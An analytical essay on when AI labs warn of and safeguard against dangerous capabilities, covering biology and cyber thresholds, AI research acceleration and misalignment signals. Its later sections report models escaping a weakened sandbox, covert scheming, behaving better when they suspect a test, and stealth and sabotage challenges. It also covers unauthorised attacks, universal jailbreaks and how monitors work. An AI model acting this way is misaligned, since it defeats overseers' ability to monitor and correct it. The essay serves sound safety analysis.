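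Anthropic was ready on time partly because it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in a new version of its policy, which took effect eight days before the launch.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises Anthropic instead for launching Opus 4 without a public definition of ASL-4. Two months earlier, the company had dropped its 2023 promise to define each level in advance. Its policy did describe the next weapons threshold as substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources, so staff could test whether Opus 4 had reached it. But the policy did not specify the safeguards for that level in any detail, which made it harder to start building them early.

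### ChatGPT agent treated as High

OpenAI gave its first biology warning in February 2025 with deep research, a tool for multi-step research on the web. It considered its models to be on the cusp of High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

OpenAI repeated the warning more firmly on 18 June, saying in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected this of some successors to its o3 model, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI had already put early versions of its new safeguards on o3 itself, which it considered below High. This let the company fix problems, including in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations, before the safeguards were required.

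On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code to complete tasks for a user. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Several of the tests showed little change. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It beat them at finding errors in laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert. The clearest improvement was in finding obscure information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

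OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its knowledge close to an expert's, but it gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

No single result showed that the model had reached High. OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements, each unimportant on its own, could together take a model past the threshold. A company that compares each new model only with the previous one may never see a jump large enough to act on.

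In another study, people with scientific training but no background in biology took two one-hour quizzes on making abrin, a poison, or anthrax. They could use ChatGPT agent for one quiz but no AI model for the other. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent for abrin and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent for anthrax. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and it tested the agent with its safeguards on. The results are therefore some evidence that the agent with safeguards was not very useful to novices, but they do not show whether the safeguards were necessary.

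### High in cybersecurity

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its next models might also reach High in cybersecurity. Scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. On 23 January 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company would reach High "soon", according to HackerNoob.tips' *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026).

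Thirteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High as a precaution. In March, it extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. By August, OpenAI was saying it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and did not mention precaution.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's next cyber threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. Critical calls for safeguards during development, so OpenAI can't deal with the risk simply by delaying a release.

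OpenAI was already tightening its security when it tested Astra. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*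 (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

The safeguards were still incomplete 11 days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a "significant number" of Astra workloads remained paused while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was also on hold until the company restarted it on 28 August.

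In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system immediately alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company applies the same rule to a single alert as to the whole model, which is to act when it cannot rule out danger.

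OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

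Human experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These results are much more direct than the biology evidence, because Astra found and exploited unknown flaws. They still leave room for judgement, because the first test for Critical refers to "many" critical systems, while the published expert results cover a browser and an operating system. OpenAI based its finding on the investigation as a whole.

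By then, OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release. In a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring because the model's own refusals don't stop every request. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

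### Whether the warnings came early enough

The table counts from each company's first public warning. Staff may have known earlier.

| Model and threshold | First public warning | Safeguards active | Later finding | Days between warning and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Undetermined at launch | 87 |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | No definitive evidence at launch | 142 |
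| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High | 57 |
| Astra, Critical in cyber | 7 August 2026 | Some from 7 August, sufficient for release by 1 September | Critical confirmed on 1 September | 0 to 25 |

None of these intervals would have been long enough to build the safeguards from nothing. Anthropic had worked towards ASL-3 for well over a year, and OpenAI's biology safeguards also drew on more than a year of work. Both companies were ready for their 2025 launches because they had started long before they warned the public, so the 87 and 142 days are poor estimates of lead time.

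Safeguards that met the deadline could also be unfinished. The UK's AISI found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, meaning methods that reliably got past OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI fixed all seven, but when it described the results, it had not yet given AISI the updated system to retest.

For Astra, there was no buffer between the specific warning and the threshold. The model that prompted the warning on 7 August was the same one OpenAI confirmed as Critical 25 days later, so it may already have been past the threshold when the tests finished. OpenAI had to pause work because it had not completed the safeguards in advance. It acted quickly after the warning, but an earlier version of Astra may have had the same abilities under the older controls.

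OpenAI had a more general warning six months earlier, when it first treated a model as High in cyber. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, capability grew by a factor of about 2.4 between that launch and the Astra warning, and possibly more. A company that treats High as its early warning of Critical would therefore need to start work on the Critical safeguards as soon as a model reaches High.

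The four cases may also make warnings look more reliable than they are, because a model that crossed a threshold without triggering any warning would not appear in the table.

### Blocked work and slower research

Safeguards against misuse stop some legitimate work. OpenAI tested one of ChatGPT agent's biology monitors on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous ones, but 35 per cent of the examples it flagged were harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms because it preferred blocking some safe uses to missing a larger number of dangerous ones.

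The share of stopped conversations that are harmless could be much higher in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users have 100,000 conversations about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that stops 84 per cent of the dangerous conversations and 1 per cent of the rest will stop 84 dangerous conversations and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the conversations it stops will be harmless, though 99 per cent of all harmless conversations will be unaffected.

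Companies can reduce this burden by exempting users they trust. Organisations can apply to Anthropic for exemptions from some classifier blocks, which it grants after checking their legitimacy and security. OpenAI planned a similar programme for biologists that would still block help with weapons.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, whereas the task stops in software that uses the model through OpenAI's API.

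Defenders of computer systems lose most from restrictions on a model's cyber skills, because they need to find the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders later. If attackers can get similar help elsewhere, each week that defenders wait gives attackers an advantage.

The safeguards also burden OpenAI. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored models, and it reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. These burdens make it more credible that the company took the warning seriously.

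### When "cannot rule out" replaces a finding

Three weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether the companies' tests measured the risk of amateurs making bioweapons. If they do not, a company may be unable to rule out a threshold because its tests are weak rather than because its model is dangerous. Outsiders would see the same announcement of a precautionary activation in either case.

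The phrase also gives a company some discretion over timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's virology score was in the range that could neither rule ASL-3 in nor out, and its uplift result was too imprecise to exclude an uplift of 2.8. Yet in February, before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. In May, with the safeguards ready, Anthropic could no longer rule the threshold out for Opus 4. Opus 4 scored higher, and several testers noticed a real difference, so the change may have been entirely justified. But because the evidence and the safeguards' readiness changed over the same period, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the new judgment.

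Anthropic defends early safeguards by arguing that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Waiting for a definite result would mean either holding the model back for months or releasing it with weaker protection while tests continued. Users also face the same safeguards whether the company has confirmed that a model crossed the threshold or has only been unable to rule it out.

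I find this convincing as a reason to act early, but less so as a reason never to settle the question.

Without a later finding on whether the model had reached the threshold, nobody learns whether the warning level was too low, about right or too high, and the company has little basis for setting the next one.

Astra shows that a finding can follow within weeks, at least in cybersecurity, where experts can let a model attack real software in an isolated environment and see whether it succeeds. In biology, companies have to rely on indirect tests, but they could still publish a date by which they will either reach a conclusion or explain what evidence is missing.

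### A laboratory trial of novices

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether the 2025 biology activations were false alarms. The trial, which had 153 participants, tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with practical laboratory work, rather than with plans or quizzes. Of the participants with access to the models, 5.2 per cent completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

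These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few successes to measure the effect precisely. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a fifth of the control group's success rate to 2.8 times it. The models may have made no difference, but the result does not rule out a substantial benefit. The top of the interval happens to match the uplift limit Anthropic used for its planning trial, but the two trials measured different things.

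The result does count against the more alarming interpretation of the planning trials. Opus 4 multiplied scores for written plans by two and a half, but access to models from the same period did not visibly help novices complete the lab work. Hands-on skill may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Anthropic's own experts had disagreed about this.

The safeguards are also mainly meant to stop novices who are more resourceful and persistent than average. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent worried most about such people, and a trial of 153 people may include few of them. The trial does not cover later models, which may give better practical help.

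Anthropic and OpenAI may well have raised false alarms in 2025, in the sense that they activated safeguards for models that had not reached the threshold. That would not make their decisions mistakes, because neither company claimed that its model had crossed the threshold, and neither had this trial's results when it decided. The safeguards were narrow restrictions on biology questions, and even a modest probability of helping someone cause a pandemic would have justified them.

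## Warnings based on forecasts and on the pace of research

Precautionary activation starts with an existing model that staff can test. A company can also act on a forecast, preparing safeguards because it expects a later model to reach a threshold. A forecast can come early enough for safeguards that take years to build, but the company must then accept costs and delays because of a capability nobody has yet measured.

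Forecasts matter most for automated AI research, because the danger there is that progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, an eight-fold buffer lasts a year. If AI systems then help their developer progress twice as fast, capability doubles every two months and the same buffer lasts six months.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to warn of, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. For the pace of AI research, leading indicators include how much code AI systems write, how much faster staff think they are working, and how well a company expects its next model to score. The main lagging indicator is the trend in benchmark scores across finished models.

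That trend is slow to show a change because a model's scores reflect research done months earlier. Analysts also need several models to tell a steeper trend from one unusually good result. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January, the company finishes a model every two months, and its analysts want to see three models before they accept that the trend has changed. They confirm the change at the end of June, and by then the eight-fold buffer is used up.

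Leading indicators give earlier notice but are more loosely connected to progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. When Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, they all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

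Even a correct estimate of researchers' output does not give the pace of progress. Suppose an experiment takes ten days to program and another ten to run. If AI makes the programming twelve times faster, the whole experiment takes just under 11 days instead of 20, so the researcher gets results less than twice as fast.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a leading and a lagging indicator for its Critical threshold in AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is the five-fold acceleration over 2024, sustained for several months.

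Critics argue that both indicators come too late. If "several" months means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the lagging indicator, in addition to any progress it made while the pace was rising. The leading indicator comes earlier, but a company whose models already outdo its best researchers has little time left to prepare. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, gives earlier warning, but it too describes a substantial effect on research.

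Some critics want OpenAI to halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. This would give outsiders a number to check. But two months is about 340 working hours, and METR's older tasks gave reliable estimates only up to 16 hours.

### How Anthropic defines a doubled pace

To count its threshold as met, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, so a forecast is enough. A doubling means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. The threshold can also be met through AI replacing the company's research staff.

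Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second comparison makes it harder to mistake recovery from a slow period for a new acceleration. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

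Anthropic does not specify a probability or date for "expect". If unnecessary preparation would cost $60 million and being caught unprepared would cost $1 billion, preparing is worthwhile once the chance of a doubling exceeds about 6 per cent. A company that waited until a doubling seemed more likely than not would be acting much too late.

### From August to November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's public version, in which Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

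Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and used one of its indicators to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

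In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible, though not likely, that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

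For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees, but did not themselves test the unreleased models. Most of the METR staff concluded that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

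Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

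METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published in German by uncutnews.ch, notes that METR might be overstating the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, or understating it if some growth rates have risen again recently.

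In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

| Date in 2026 | Source | Conclusion | What it covers |
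|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public risk report | Acceleration below two | Models up to July |
| 5 November | METR, review of that report | Plausible that models had crossed the threshold | The models of 15 July |
| 5 November | METR, assessment | Acceleration of about two | Pace in October |
| 9 November | Anthropic, system card | Threshold not met, but uncertain | Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic, prospectus | Threshold met | Expected models and overall pace |

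### How the statements fit together

The August report and METR's review describe almost the same number but emphasize different things. METR's October estimate could reasonably be higher than the July one because it included newer models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The assessment calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

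The system card and the prospectus are compatible because the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows Anthropic to meet the threshold before any existing model does. But a rate of progress describes a series of models, so it is unclear what it would mean for Mythos 5.2 alone to have doubled it. Anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic thought it stood relative to the threshold.

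Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages. He also found that the company had changed its warning to investors. On 26 October, Anthropic said it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already missed one in this way. That admission is the best evidence for using forecasts, because a company with full access to its own data still recognised a change too late.

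### Mowshowitz's objection

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision not to apply the threshold to the new model and accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. Only days earlier, METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz calls such decisions "a function of vibes", because staff gather data and then rely on an overall impression, though he thinks the results are usually good. His earlier post on the assessment reports that Cotra, who read her METR colleagues' report alongside the policy, also thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

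"Not met" was defensible as a claim about what Anthropic had observed. Treating METR's interval for the index as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 per cent chance that growth had at least doubled. That chance could be lower still against the policy's second baseline, Anthropic's fastest earlier progress. If that progress was 1.2 times the average for March 2024 to October 2025, a rate 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate.

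"Not met" is much harder to defend as a claim about what Anthropic expected. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this, and Anthropic announced the opposite conclusion a day later. Mowshowitz's complaint is therefore strongest as a criticism of what Anthropic left out of the system card.

### What outsiders could not see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks and forecasts of future models' scores. METR could disclose that these redactions mattered to its conclusions, but readers cannot check its judgement.

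Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would increase the danger by showing other companies how to go faster. He promised a report within weeks on the company's pace and its position under its own policy.

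His argument is reasonable for training methods and research results, but weaker for the forecast. Anthropic could publish the probability it gives to a doubling, the date by which it expects one and the baseline it uses, without revealing how its researchers achieved the speed-up. Outsiders could later check the forecast. The prospectus gives no date or expected size for the acceleration.

The policy may not require outside review of the next risk report either. Anthropic must obtain a review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, one that it concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. A determination based on future models does not clearly make any current model highly capable. Anthropic could close this gap by making the company-wide determination sufficient to require a review.

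### Whether the warning left enough time

Two of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold were unfinished when it made the determination. The central records of AI development, which Anthropic's AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour, are due seven weeks later, on 1 January 2027. The broad security improvements are due almost eight months later.

If the pace of progress has already doubled, those eight months will bring as much improvement as nearly 16 months used to. So whether the warning was early depends on when the models Anthropic had in mind arrive. Anthropic has time to finish if it expects them in the autumn of 2027, but if it expects them in January, only the records might be ready. Readers can't tell from the prospectus which date is closer to the truth.

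### How well forecasts have done

Several informed people underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in 2026. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's published estimate rose from at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR's report, to about 1.7 times in a later system card.

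These forecasts may have been less wrong than they look, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3. But the possible error is large enough to make a buffer too short. If capability doubled every four months before the acceleration, an eight-fold buffer lasts just over nine months at 1.3 times the old pace and six months at twice the old pace. A developer that planned for the slower pace and got the faster one would have about three months less than it expected.

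Analysts can test a forecasting method by hiding the most recent results, predicting them from the older ones and measuring the error. Epoch AI used this test on four measures of capability to compare forecasts ranging from straight lines to curves that steepen as they rise. It found acceleration on three of the measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

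The choice of curve can matter a lot even over a short period. Suppose an index rose by 10 points two years ago and by 12 last year. Over the next two years, it will gain 24 points if it keeps rising by 12 a year, but almost 32 if the yearly gain keeps growing by 20 per cent. The difference is about one and a half doublings of the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb.

Testing a forecasting method on past data also cannot reveal a change that has not happened yet, as AISI found when new models exceeded its cyber trend. A curve fitted before reasoning models appeared included no data from them, so a developer should allow for larger errors than its method has made in the past.

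The 2025 warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI about their next models look more successful, but they are poor tests of accuracy because neither company established at the time that its model had crossed the threshold. To measure the accuracy of its forecasts, a company would have to record a probability and a date in advance, and later establish whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### A shared limit based on predicting text

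On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different basis for warnings and limits. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, testers record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With N tokens, the score is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

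A lower score means better prediction. The Vanguard USA reports the figures OpenAI published, which come from parts of OpenAI's internal codebase kept out of training. The third column converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric average), assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | OpenAI's observation |
|---|---|---|---|
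| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Began to resolve open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Expects further transformative capabilities |

Perplexity is a practical warning measure because developers can calculate it during training without designing new dangerous tasks. It also changes gradually, whereas scores on a hard task may stay flat until a model suddenly succeeds. If developers agreed on a limit of 0.70, they could set a warning level slightly higher and estimate the time remaining from their recent rate of improvement.

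Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks. Developers also use different training data and test sets, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. These problems matter because the relevant scores are close together. If a model scored 0.03 higher on one company's test set than on another's, that would be half the gap between 0.76 and 0.70.

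Another weakness is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stop just short of the limit and keep improving its models through reasoning, which would shrink the buffer without changing the measurement. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this by basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

Developers would promise not to cross the shared limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If safeguards were late, developers would delay the next model instead of leaving it unprotected, so they would not have to predict how long the safeguards would take.

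OpenAI said that publishing its scores gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic had weighed a similar conflict differently when it redacted METR's report. The Vanguard USA found no mention of any other developer agreeing to the proposal. If only one company stopped at the limit, it would fall behind the others. A company that could decide for itself when it had met the monitoring milestone might not stop for long.

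## Warning signs of misaligned behaviour

A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The danger depends on both what the model can do and what it tends to do, which is called its propensity. Developers can measure a propensity by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and counting how often it does. Deciding how far below a dangerous level to set the warning is much harder.

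### Propensities have no doubling time

The formula for the warning level depends on a doubling time, which developers can estimate because most capabilities improve from one model to the next. Misbehaviour, however, can rise or fall between models. Anthropic tested recent Claude models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

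| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, yet the model left the sandbox less than a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will behave better or worse than the last, let alone by how much.

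Further training can also quickly change how often a model misbehaves. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Training that accidentally rewards the wrong behaviour could presumably raise the rate just as fast, so a low rate today does not guarantee that it will stay low for any given number of months.

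The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the situation. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, but in up to 8 per cent when the automated auditor running the scenarios tried to provoke misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found four kinds of failure in high-stakes simulations, including models that secretly changed code and models that helped users commit fraud. A developer that tested for only one of these kinds would have learned little about the others.

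Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra differ on whether it is more prone to misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's broader tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But AISI found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. These results can both be true, but they don't give developers a single figure for Astra's propensity to compare with a warning level.

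### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that this awareness made their models less likely to act covertly, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement after training. Gemini models also usually behaved more safely when they recognised a test, though recognising it sometimes led them to misbehave.

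Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of scenarios it believes are real and 1 per cent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in a fifth of the scenarios, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8.2 per cent. If a later version suspects a test in four-fifths of them, testers will measure 2.8 per cent. The measured rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the model is as likely as before to misbehave in real use.

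This matters for the Claude results because Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. But suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.1 was never suspicious, and Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying tendencies but never left the sandbox when suspicious, Mythos 5.2 would have had to be suspicious in about 85 per cent of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 21 to 3.1 per cent.

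Developers can track a model's suspicion that it is being tested as a separate warning sign. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company suggested that developers monitor whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for when this should block further work. Such a threshold would show when behavioural tests were becoming unreliable, even if the measured rate of misbehaviour was still falling. But it would miss a model that recognised a test without showing it.

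### Testing for the abilities misalignment would need

Developers often avoid these problems by basing the warning on capability. A model cannot secretly undermine its overseers unless it understands its situation and can act without attracting their attention. Testers can measure both abilities by instructing the model to use them, so the result depends less on what the model would choose to do. The result can still be too low if testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities or the model underperforms on purpose.

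Google DeepMind has used this approach since February 2025, when it defined two levels of instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how to achieve a goal).

| Framework | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Level 1: enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control without further safeguards | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses |
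| February 2025 | Level 2: the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs | No safeguard yet, only research |
| September 2025 | Both levels exploratory and "for illustration only" | No explicit criteria for accepting the risk |
| April 2026 | Stealth and situational awareness TCL, defined almost exactly as Level 1 was | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, and more safeguards if it is unacceptable |

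Under the 2025 levels, Google DeepMind would start monitoring at Level 1, and monitoring would no longer be enough at Level 2. The company would have the time between the two levels to invent something better, but it never estimated how long that would be.

In 2026, Google DeepMind turned Level 1 into one of its lower-tier Tracked Capability Levels and dropped Level 2. The company now covers severe misalignment risk through its thresholds for AI research. It also has a new formal process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable for wide release and high-risk internal uses. However, monitoring is now only one example of a safeguard it might add, and no published level marks the point at which monitoring stops working.

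The 2026 process considers a model's propensities only after the model reaches the tier. Google DeepMind can then accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities needed for significant harm. Tests are weak support for that judgement, because a model reaches the tier partly by being good at working out its circumstances, the ability that most undermines tests of its propensities. Evidence from ordinary use would be more convincing, because there is no test for the model to recognise.

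### How Gemini models did on the 2025 tests

Google DeepMind uses separate challenges for stealth and situational awareness. In the stealth challenges, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. One puts it in a customer-support job where cheating would let it close more tickets, but an overseer might catch it. The situational awareness challenges test whether the model can reason about the software environment it is running in and change it to reach a goal. In one, it has to notice that it needs more tools and give itself access to them.

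Google DeepMind argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the best humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports tests of an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 50 attempts at each challenge. The model never succeeded at eight of the 11 situational awareness challenges, and its highest success rate on the other three was 42 per cent. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth challenges, but scored about 44 and 35 per cent on the other two, similar to human performance.

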